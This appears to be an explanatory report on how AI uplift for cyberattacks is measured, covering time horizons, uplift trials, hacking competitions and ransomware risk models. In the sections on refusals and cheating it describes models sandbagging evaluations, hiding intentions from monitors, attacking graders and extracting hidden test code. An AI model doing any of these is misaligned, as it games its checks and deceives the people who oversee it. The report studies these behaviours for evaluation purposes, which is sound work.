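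Pass@k is a suitable measure when an attacker can retry without being noticed. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on his own computer can run the model a hundred times without the software's maker learning of the failures. He only has to recognise a success, which is easy if the program crashes or gives him control. A criminal who doesn't care which company he robs can also treat each new target as another attempt.

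Pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, is a better guide if the first failure would alert the defenders. In many attacks, a failure might alert them but won't always. For example, if each failed attempt carries a 30% chance that defenders notice the attacker and lock him out permanently, a model that succeeds on 20% of attempts will eventually get him in about 45% of the time.

A single attempt can include several answers. In the AISI cyber tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the model was told whether it had completed the task, so it could keep looking after a wrong answer. Real attackers often get this information too, for example by finding out whether a stolen password works. But a wrong password can leave a trace in the target's records, while a wrong answer in the test only uses tokens.

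Evaluators also have to decide whether to use a large token budget for one long attempt or several short ones. Short attempts let the model start afresh more often, but a task that takes 30 million tokens in a single attempt can't be completed in 5-million-token attempts, however many the model gets. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped least on tasks in which the model's actions change a persistent environment, such as a network under attack.

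### How evaluators calculate a time horizon

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were. METR, an American research non-profit, developed a measure based on how long a task would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. Peters, who applied the method to cyberattacks, values it mainly because policymakers can understand it.

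The calculation has four steps:

1. Time skilled people on each task, or ask experts to estimate the time.
2. Run the model on every task, preferably several times.
3. Fit a curve for the probability of success against the logarithm of the human time.
4. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The logarithm makes a doubling from 5 to 10 minutes count as much as a doubling from 5 to 10 hours. The usual curve is the logistic, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

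p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H/t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, H is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls with each doubling of task length. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero, so p is one half. In the simplest version, a program finds the values of H and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

Suppose that the fit gives a 50% horizon of 3 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling:

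| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 77% |
| 1.5 hours | 65% |
| 3 hours | 50% |
| 6 hours | 35% |
| 12 hours | 23% |

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.386. Dividing this by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter than 3 hours. Since 2^2.31 is about 4.96, the 80% horizon is 180 / 4.96, or about 36 minutes.

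The same model can have a horizon of 3 hours or 36 minutes, depending on the success rate the evaluator chose. The gap depends on the slope. If the slope were 1.2, the 80% horizon would be about 81 minutes rather than 36.

Time horizons describe how long a task would take a person, not how long the model works. In AISI's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning an estimated 80% success rate on tasks that take a person 16 minutes. That estimate applies only with 2.5 million tokens per task and only to tasks similar to those in AISI's narrow suite. AISI adds that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

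### How fast the horizons have grown

Researchers use horizons mostly to measure progress, by estimating how many months the best models' horizon takes to double. In November 2025, AISI's estimate for cyber tasks was 8 months. By February 2026 it was 4.7 months, measured since late 2024 with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Leaving out any one model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. In May, AISI couldn't yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

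Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, reached a similar estimate in a study with ten professional security experts and 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019. Peters had found about 5 months in June 2025. For comparison, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on general software tasks.

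| Estimate | Success level | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| METR's software tasks, calculated by AISI | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Studies agree that horizons double in months, but the horizons themselves are inconsistent across studies. Peters estimated a horizon of 6 minutes at 50% success for the best models of June 2025. Lyptus estimated roughly 3 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released eight months later. That increase is almost five doublings, which should have taken about two years at either study's pace. Much of the difference probably comes from the methods. Peters acknowledges that he ran each model only once per task and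 relied heavily on AI to estimate how long the tasks would take humans.

Token budgets also affect the horizons. When Lyptus gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. By Lyptus's doubling time, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

### When the longest tasks are too easy

An evaluation can't reliably measure a model's horizon if the model solves nearly all the longest tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on six tasks of 10 hours each, and the slope is 0.6. The chance of solving all six would be 1.6% if its true 50% horizon were 10 hours, 46% if it were 100 hours, and 90% if it were 1,000 hours. Larger horizons always fit these results better, so the best fit is infinite, and only failures on long tasks can set an upper limit.

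AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt despite a cap of 2.5 million tokens. The error ranges for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 therefore extend far upward. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

AISI has since published estimates with larger token budgets. For frontier models, it found an 80% horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If the doubling time with the smaller budget were still 4.7 months, it would be about 2.9 months with the larger one. AISI doesn't give the 2.9-month figure, and the 4.7-month doubling time may have changed.

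The 14-hour estimate needs particular caution. The longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours, so unless AISI has added longer ones, the estimate extends the curve beyond the data. AISI used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values and can keep the estimate finite, but it can't replace results from longer tasks.

After the Zero Energy tests in December, AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). But results from the range can't be used to estimate a new doubling time, because three models on one network don't show how success changes with task length.

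Epoch AI tracks progress with a cyber version of its AI capabilities index instead of a time horizon. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the index to estimate how far GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model, trails the best closed ones. Researchers can still use such an index to compare models after a set of timed tasks has become too easy for them, but its scores don't translate directly into hours of expert work.

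### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

Refusals lower a model's score without reducing its ability. If a model could solve 80 of 100 tasks but refused a random half of the 100, it would score about 40. In the tests reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI turned off the model's cyber classifiers, filters meant to block harmful activity, to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened. Scores from such tests can't be compared directly with scores from the public version of the model.

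A model might also do badly on purpose, perhaps because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions. It would have to recognise that it was being tested to do this selectively. METR (2026) observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment. Such reasoning makes deliberate underperformance possible but isn't evidence that it happened.

Scores alone are unlikely to expose such behaviour because surprising failures are fairly normal. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Evaluators can also look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI gave METR access to the raw reasoning, and METR approves of OpenAI's practice of not training against it, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR also warns that future models that show fewer signs of misconduct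 may have learned to avoid detection.

A model can also score higher when it detects that it is being tested. If it infers that a solution exists, it may keep searching, and if it infers that a program will grade its work, it may attack that program.

### Cheating

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, shows how much a result can depend on how evaluators treat cheating. The evaluation covered general software tasks, not cyberattacks. METR defines cheating as trying to improve a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it submitted work containing exploits meant to reveal the hidden tests.

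METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had previously tested with the same type of scaffold. It calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

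The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double about every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress.

Each of the three ways to score cheating attempts has a flaw. Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard method, may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which made the interval very wide.

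METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve the publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Cheating is harder to classify in a cyber test than in other tests because breaking into the grading system is itself a cyberattack. A model that steals the flag from the evaluator's server instead of breaking the code in the challenge hasn't shown skill at codebreaking, but it has shown that it can attack a server. Evaluators would lose that information if they recorded only a failure, so they can exclude the attempt from the codebreaking score and report the break-in separately.

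METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task both affect how often models cheat. An instruction to "get the flag" may not make clear whether the grader is off limits, so two evaluators who word the task differently could find different rates of cheating in the same model.

Time horizons are also especially vulnerable to leaked solutions, because test suites contain few long tasks. If the solution to one of AISI's six longest tasks leaked, a sixth of the tasks at that length would become unreliable.

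## Trials that compare people with and without AI

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people an AI model, set others the same tasks without it, and compare the results. Evaluators began with looser comparisons, such as an early 2024 study in which AISI and Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, examined whether language models could help novices carry out cyberattacks. The models were faster than a web search but in many cases gave broadly the same information, according to Verdict's *AI can enhance capabilities of novice hackers, UK's AI Safety Institute finds*. But a novice can read a correct explanation of a flaw and still fail to exploit it, so researchers need to watch people attempt the whole task.

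### How a trial separates the model from the person

Suppose researchers let 100 volunteers decide for themselves whether to use AI in a hacking challenge. The ones who choose AI may also be better with computers, and their skill would then look like an effect of the model. Random assignment removes this problem, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups get larger. A typical trial has four steps:

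1. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, and test their skills.
2. They sort the participants into skill tiers, such as novices and technical users, and randomly choose half of each tier to use AI. The rest form the control group.
3. Everyone gets the same tasks and the same time limit.
4. The researchers compare the two groups on outcomes that they chose before the trial, called endpoints.

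Assigning people to groups within each skill tier prevents most of the skilled participants from ending up in one group by chance. It also lets researchers estimate uplift separately for each tier.

Researchers choose endpoints in advance because a trial with many outcomes will usually produce an impressive result on at least one by chance. A trial with three attack chains, two skill tiers and three measures of success has 18 possible comparisons. If AI had no effect on any of them and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one statistically significant result at the 5% level would still be about 60%.

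The researchers also have to count everyone they assigned to each group. If frustrated AI users leave early and the researchers exclude them, the AI group will look more successful than it was.

### Completion, progress and speed

Completion, the share of participants who finish the attack, is the outcome closest to real harm, but it provides little information when almost everyone fails. In that case, researchers can compare progress, the number of stages participants complete. AI might help every novice past the second of five stages without helping anyone finish, which would raise progress but leave completion unchanged.

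Speed is harder to compare fairly because only the people who finish have a finishing time. In the following invented trial, each group has ten novices and eight hours:

| Group | Times of those who finished | Average time | Finished within 2 hours | Finished within 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2, 3 and 4 hours | 3 hours | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| With AI | 1, 1.5, 2, 7, 7 and 7 hours | 4.25 hours | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

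The AI group is ahead at both time limits, but its average finishing time is higher because AI helped three weaker participants finish late who would otherwise not have finished. This makes AI seem to slow people down. AI could also wrongly seem to save time if bad advice from the model made slow workers give up, leaving only the fast ones in the average. Researchers can avoid both errors by comparing the share of each whole group that has finished by each hour.

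### The RAND trial

AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 participants three attack chains to complete, with challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Only half of the participants could use AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All were leading models at some point in 2025 but are now well behind the best.

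The participants used the models as chatbots, so they had to act on the advice themselves. Sperisen and colleagues report that participants had eight hours for the harder challenges, and some of the technical users had a background in cybersecurity. Even so, nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

Estimates of uplift in completion were generally not statistically significant in any skill tier. The clearest gains were on the easiest chain:

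| Comparison | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in completion on the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge, with AI compared with without | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

Aguirre and colleagues think that novices may gain more because AI levels out differences in skill, as other studies have found. Technical participants could also have gained less simply because they had less room to improve. If 85% of them could finish the easiest chain without help, for instance, AI could add at most 15 percentage points. The speed ratios weren't statistically significant either, and they may be biased in the same way as the invented example because they leave out everyone who failed.

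AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and attribute it to some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. They advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. But the evidence for this threat is limited, because a novice who gets stuck after the first question hasn't completed an attack.

The safeguards also affected the result. Half of the AI users met a refusal, and 40% of those (about 16 people) needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the help that novices get from commercial chatbots with safeguards on. People using a model without refusals might have gained more, but the trial had no such group.

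### What a trial of this size can detect

A result is usually called significant if a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when AI had no effect. The power of a trial is its chance of getting a significant result when AI does have an effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. The smallest difference that a trial can detect with 80% power is approximately:

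smallest difference = 2.8 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

Here p₁ is the success rate of the control group, p₂ is the success rate with AI, and n is the number of people in each group. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. Since p₂ depends on the difference, people usually solve the equation by trying values until both sides match.

RAND had about 78 people in each group. If 30% of the control group succeed, the formula gives a smallest difference of about 22 percentage points. Smaller effects require many more people:

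| People in each group | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 20 | 40 points |
| 39 | 30 points |
| 78 | 22 points |
| 350 | 10 points |
| 1,370 | 5 points |

Estimates for a single skill tier are less precise because each tier contains only some of the participants. Suppose that RAND's two tiers were equally large, with 39 novices in each group, and that 12 novices finished the easiest chain without AI and 19 with it. These invented counts would give the 18-point gain. The 95% interval would run from about −3 to 39 points, so the data would be compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage from AI to a gain more than double the measured one. If AI actually raised completion from 30% to 48%, a trial with groups of this size would fail to detect the effect about six times in ten.

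The evidence for a difference between tiers is even weaker. Novices gained 13 points more than technical participants, but with tiers of this size the margin of error on that difference would be about 30 points. RAND is appropriately cautious in titling this finding "limited evidence of higher uplift among novices".

The non-significant result on the easiest chain therefore doesn't rule out uplift. RAND's evidence against a large uplift is much stronger for the harder chains, because the gain from AI can't be larger than the success rate with AI. If 2 of 78 people with AI complete a chain, the true success rate is probably below 9%, so the uplift in completion is probably below 9 percentage points, even if nobody succeeds without AI. A large gain in completing the harder chains is thus very unlikely for people like RAND's participants using 2025 chatbots, though the trial could have missed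 a gain in how far they got.

A trial of AI help with laboratory biology had a similar outcome. METR (2026) reports that AI seemed to help novices with individual steps but had no significant effect on success across the three core tasks together. Most experts had expected otherwise, and several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. Although its estimate of uplift was uncertain, the trial also established how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that was too small to settle the question but gave its researchers practice in running such a study.

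### Meta's earlier trial

Meta tried to measure cyber uplift in 2024, while preparing to release Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model that is now far out of date. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, in which 62 Meta volunteers, half of them experts in attacking computer systems, attempted hacking challenges. Meta compared their work with the model to their work with a search engine, and found no significant uplift in completion and only marginal benefits for novices.

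When participants work first without a model and then with it, researchers can compare each person's two results, which reduces the effect of differences in skill. But participants may do better the second time because they have had practice, or worse because they are tired or the second challenge is harder. Researchers can reduce this problem by having half of the participants use the model first.

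Wan and colleagues acknowledge that success rates varied widely between participants and that their study could detect only large effects. As a rough guide, a trial with two separate groups of 31 people and a 30% success rate in the control group could reliably detect a difference of about 33 percentage points. The result was reasonable evidence that Llama 3 405B didn't turn ordinary employees into competent hackers, but the study could easily have missed a gain of 10 or 15 points.

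### Problems that more participants don't solve

A larger trial gives a more precise result, but it may still measure the wrong thing. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies in cybersecurity, biology and other fields for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The median study had 110 participants, so RAND's was larger than most. Many of the difficulties the researchers described were unrelated to the number of participants.

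One problem with these trials is that people in the control group can cheat by using AI. Anyone with internet access can open a chatbot, whereas participants in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere. Suppose that 30% of people succeed without AI and 50% with it. If a quarter of the control group secretly use AI and benefit as much as the group given it, the control group's success rate rises to 35% and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 15. Some researchers lend participants restricted laptops, or let them admit to cheating afterwards without penalty.

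The model can also change during the trial. A researcher planning a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that the "same exact model" had begun to refuse more requests after an update. If such an update comes halfway through a trial, the average result combines the effects of two different products. RAND's trial ran from September to January, long enough for such changes to matter. Developers could prevent this by keeping one version available to researchers until the trial ends.

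Participants know whether they have AI because there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot. People in the control group may try less hard if they feel disadvantaged, which would inflate the measured uplift. But if access to AI gives real attackers the confidence to keep going, the attacks that succeed through persistence are as harmful as those that succeed through better information. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to measure only the model's technical help or everything that changes when someone has access to it.

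Researchers can't recruit criminals for these trials, so they use students, professionals or other volunteers, who have different motives and less to lose. They also have to decide how much experience with AI the participants should have. One researcher expected little uplift for a complete novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. A trial's results can therefore become outdated even if the model stays the same, because people get better at using it.

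Finally, the tasks cover only some of the ways to attack. A novice who gets no help from AI in a test of network operations might get a lot of help writing fraudulent emails. Paskov and colleagues quote a researcher who warns that finding no uplift for one way of attacking doesn't rule it out for others.

### What changed when RAND used agents

RAND's results were out of date soon after the trial ended. In an experiment published in June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code with two newer Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and it solved every one of the same challenges in under an hour.

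RAND's experiment measured what the agent could do with minimal supervision by experienced staff. It was not a second randomised trial, because RAND recruited no participants and had no control group. Its own researchers ran the agent, and they knew that the challenges were solvable. They also stepped in when a process hung, while a novice might have waited for hours without realising that anything was wrong.

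RAND's tests also had a flaw. One model used progress that a different model had already made on a target system, which saved it time and money, so the attempt isn't a fair measure of either model. Sperisen and colleagues present this as a finding, and sensibly warn that AI agents may exploit systems whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after an earlier attack.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out complex attacks. This is plausible for undefended targets like these, but RAND didn't test whether novices can install Claude Code, give it a suitable goal and keep it running.

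Those skills now matter more than they did in the original trial. A person with a chatbot has to understand the advice, type the commands and interpret the errors, so researchers ask how much the person improves. A person with an agent may not improve at all and still succeed. What matters is whether he can start the agent and direct it. Suppose researchers give 100 novices an agent:

| Step | Novices who get this far |
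|---|---|
| Receive access to the agent | 100 |
| Install it and get it running | 60 |
| Give it a workable goal and get past its refusals | 48 |
| Reach the target with its help | 46 |

In this invented example, the agent succeeds for 46 of the 48 people who use it properly, or 96%. If 5 of 100 novices would succeed with only a search engine, the uplift is about 41 percentage points. A simpler installer could help up to 40 people at the first step, while a more capable model could help at most two more at the last step.

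Anthropic's analysis of misuse also concludes that "orchestration", the ability to get AI to link many parts of an attack together, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. The analysis covers 832 cases from banned accounts. Anthropic chose cases with enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques, so attackers who gave the model long and elaborate jobs may be overrepresented.

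### People and agents in competitions

Hacking competitions provide evidence about how people work with AI under pressure, but they usually don't randomly assign who uses it. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 of the 95 participants in a 24-hour university competition, gave them an AI assistant and analysed 2,299 chat messages. The competition had 17 new challenges, so participants couldn't look up published solutions.

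Many teams planned to work with the assistant step by step but handed it whole tasks as time ran short. Skilled participants wrote detailed prompts and got better results. Less skilled ones often repeated a request hoping for a better answer, which Tang and colleagues call "answer shopping". But knowledge of AI could partly make up for a lack of security knowledge. Some people with little hacking expertise but a lot of practice with AI achieved competitive scores, while some with moderate expertise and little AI experience solved few challenges.

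This supports the idea that a user's skill with AI affects uplift, but the study can't measure uplift itself because Tang and colleagues had no randomly chosen group working without the assistant. The 41 participants were also volunteers. People who are good with AI may also be better at learning or programming in general.

Tang and colleagues also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. At a cost of $96.32, the best one earned 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have put it second among the human teams. The researchers take this as evidence that human prompting was the bottleneck. That may be right, but this agent was the best of 12 combinations of scaffold and model, so its score overstates how well a typical agent would do. The comparison also didn't hold the model constant, because all the agents used Claude models while the participants could choose from a range of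 commercial and open-source ones.

Following one person for longer can reveal how a novice learns to use an agent. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one of its two authors, a computer science student who had about six years of experience operating and engineering computer systems but had never taken part in a hacking competition. Over nearly a year, she learned to use an agent framework called CAI, practised on five challenges and then attempted five from Austria's national competition. She found that the AI made it easier to begin by giving her an overview and a structure to follow.

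Schachner and Wachter compared her performance with survey answers from 29 people who had tried the Austrian challenges. They rightly decided against a significance test, because her results were those of one person, not a group or an average. The respondents also weren't a control group without AI, since more than half used AI to automate work and only 31% reported no experience of integrating it into their work. The case shows that a technically experienced beginner can learn to work with an agent, but it doesn't show how many others could, or how she would have done without one.

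Much larger numbers come from Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company. Its NeuroGrid competition lasted three days and had 36 challenges. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports results for 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that didn't:

| Comparison | Result for teams with AI |
|---|---|
| Solve rate, all active teams | 3.2 times as high |
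| Solve rate, top 5% of teams | 1.7 times as high (27% against 16%) |
| Speed, elite teams | 312% faster |
| Speed, lower-performing teams | 12.5% slower |

With more than 1,000 teams, chance is unlikely to explain a threefold difference, but self-selection might. Hack The Box didn't assign teams to use AI at random, and a team that arrives with a working agent has probably prepared more than a team without one. The company also grouped teams by how well they did in the competition. If AI lifts a mediocre team into the top 5%, that team counts as "elite", so the elite teams with and without AI may have had quite different levels of skill to begin with.

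The headline claim that AI hinders rookies is also doubtful because Mitchell reports that AI sometimes helped weaker teams solve more challenges. If those extra challenges took a long time, the teams would look slower even though they had achieved more, as in the invented trial earlier. Hack The Box says the weaker teams often got stuck in unproductive loops. That may well be true, but we can't distinguish between the two explanations from the average times alone.

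RAND found tentative evidence that novices gain most from AI, while Hack The Box emphasises the gains of experts. Both could be right, because novices have the most room to improve on easy tasks, which experts can already do, while experts can use an agent on hard tasks that a novice couldn't supervise. RAND's evidence has the better design and Hack The Box's has the larger sample, but neither is conclusive. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* compares the company's events from 2024 to 2026, but the models, teams and challenges all changed, so a trend across the events doesn't isolate the effect of AI either.

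A randomised trial with agents would be a better test, and it might not have to be large. If 5% of novices succeed with a search engine and 46% with an agent, as in the example above, about 20 people in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. A developer that wants to know what its new agent adds to the agents already on sale would need a much larger trial. Detecting a rise from 46% to 51% would take about 1,560 people in each group, or roughly 20 times as many participants as RAND had in total.

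## From test scores to estimates of harm

Even a large, well-run trial measures only how AI changes an attacker's chance of success. The damage also depends on how many people attack, how often, whom they choose and how much each successful attack harms the victim. Tripling the success rate of an attack that nobody attempts does no harm, but helping fraudsters send more emails may do a lot, even if each email is no more likely to work.

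Risk modellers combine these factors in a formula:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Take an invented example. Twenty gangs extort money from hotel groups, and each gang makes 50 attempts a year. Four per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. An AI model then attracts ten more gangs, lets every gang make twice as many attempts and raises the success rate to 6%. The last two columns of the table add a change that has nothing to do with the model:

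| | Without AI | With AI | With AI and better defences | With AI and a limit on cashing out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Attempts per gang | 50 | 100 | 100 | about 33 |
| Chance of success | 4% | 6% | 3% | 6% |
| Successful attacks | 40 | 180 | 90 | 60 |
| Damage per year | $8 million | $36 million | $18 million | $12 million |

The damage rises to 4.5 times its original level (1.5 × 2 × 1.5), although no single factor more than doubles. A trial that measured only the success rate would have shown a 50% increase.

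If defenders halve the gangs' success rate by repairing software faster, the damage is 2.25 times the original instead of 4.5 times. To cancel the increase, they would have to cut the success rate from 6% to about 1.3%.

In the last column, the gangs depend on money launderers who can handle only 60 ransoms a year, and the gangs stop attacking once they can't collect. Further help with hacking then does no additional harm until they find more launderers. If the gangs kept attacking in the hope of being paid later, victims would still have to repair their systems, so the limit on laundering would prevent less damage.

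### A ransomware model in numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from December 2025, applies this formula to nine types of attack. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, led the research. The scenarios range in sophistication from an amateur redirecting invoice payments to a state's best hacking unit stealing designs from an aerospace company. The others include ransomware, denial-of-service attacks and sabotage of electricity networks. The team kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help, so the nine aren't representative of cyberattacks in general.

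For each scenario, the team first estimated the annual damage if AI gave attackers no real help. Its most detailed example is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. To estimate the number of gangs, it started with all "affiliates", groups that use ransomware supplied by a larger criminal organisation, and narrowed them down:

1. About 700 affiliates exist, of which perhaps 200 are gangs of about ten people.
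2. Of those, 40% target companies of this size, which leaves 80.
3. Of those, 40% both steal and encrypt the victim's data, which leaves 32.
4. Of those, 29% break in through a software flaw, which leaves about 10.

The team assumed that each of 10 gangs makes 200 attempts a year. It multiplied the chances of success at each stage, such as 60% for getting in and 50% for running the first harmful program, to get a 6.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds. It estimated the damage at about $0.8 million per successful attack, mostly the cost of recovery. The baseline is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

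These inputs are rough. The team put the number of gangs between 1 and 40 and the number of attempts between 75 and 500. The 40% in the third step comes from a single article, which the team chose because its figure was the easiest to use. Other sources found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, though some of those gangs may not have encrypted anything. If 80% of gangs both stole and encrypted data, the estimate would double to about $204 million.

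### Guessing what a benchmark score means for an attack

To estimate the effect of AI, the team needed to connect test scores with the factors in the formula. It chose two benchmarks described earlier, Cybench (hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (real software flaws). It then asked experts questions such as how likely the gang is to gain higher privileges on the victim's network if its AI model can solve a particular benchmark task and all the easier ones.

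The team used a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. It invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked only on the ransomware scenario above. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had 50 questions per round. Each answer needed a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence.

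For the other eight scenarios, the team used simulated experts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in each of five professional roles, such as malware analyst and network defender. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The link between benchmarks and the steps of an attack is the weakest part of the risk model. Some of the pairings are reasonable, such as using BountyBench to estimate the chance of breaking in through a website. But the team used Cybench to estimate the chance that a victim pays, because it contains cryptography puzzles and the quality of the encryption might affect negotiations. An AI model could be excellent at cryptography and still be no help in persuading a victim to pay. Many of the experts felt they couldn't generalise from the benchmark to this step.

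The team also had to convert each benchmark score into a single "hardest task" that current AI could solve. This was awkward for BountyBench, because the best agent the team knew of had solved tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47, ranked by the team from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so the team treated the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14. The agent had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks. The conversion may therefore overstate how reliably it solves easy tasks and understate how hard a task it can solve.

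Nobody has the data to check whether the experts' answers are right. The closest evidence comes from RAND. Nearly everyone in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues failed the harder challenges, but an agent with newer models later solved them. An expert could not have predicted both results from a benchmark score alone, because they would also have needed to know who was operating the model and whether it could act by itself.

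Small errors also build up when modellers multiply estimates. Six of the ten factors in the ransomware study are chances of success at separate steps. If experts overestimate each one by 10%, the combined chance is 77% too high.

### What the ransomware model estimates

The team combined the answers with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. Businesses already use this technique for cyber risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes FAIR, a method that expresses a company's risk as an expected loss in dollars per year. In SaferAI's version, each run has three steps:

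1. Choose one of the experts at random.
2. Draw a value for every factor from the range that this expert considered plausible.
3. Multiply the values to get the annual damage.

After 100,000 runs with the simulated experts, the results for the ransomware scenario were as follows. The AI columns give the most likely value, with the range that contains the middle 90% of runs in brackets:

| | Baseline | AI of 2025 | AI that can solve the hardest chosen tasks |
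|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Damage per year | $102 million | $103 million ($9 million–$1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

The team calculates uplift from average damage, which this table doesn't include. The $102 million in the first column comes from multiplying best guesses together once, while the $103 million in the second is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a few enormous values, which make its average higher than its peak. The $1 million difference between the columns is therefore not an estimate of the damage AI adds. The success rates aren't comparable either, because the 6.4% leaves out the victim's decision to pay and the other two figures probably include it. Including the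 team's 30% chance of payment would lower the 6.4% baseline to about 1.9%.

The two AI columns are comparable with each other. The most likely damage nearly doubles between them, but the range for the 2025 AI column alone covers a factor of about 200. The increase is still meaningful because part of the uncertainty affects both columns equally. If the world has four times as many ransomware gangs as the team thinks, both totals are too low by the same factor and their ratio is unchanged.

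The average estimated risk with 2025 AI was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs, which the simulated experts attributed to AI's ability to research recipients and write personalized emails. The paper's summary calls the overall result "systematic uplift", but the estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies.

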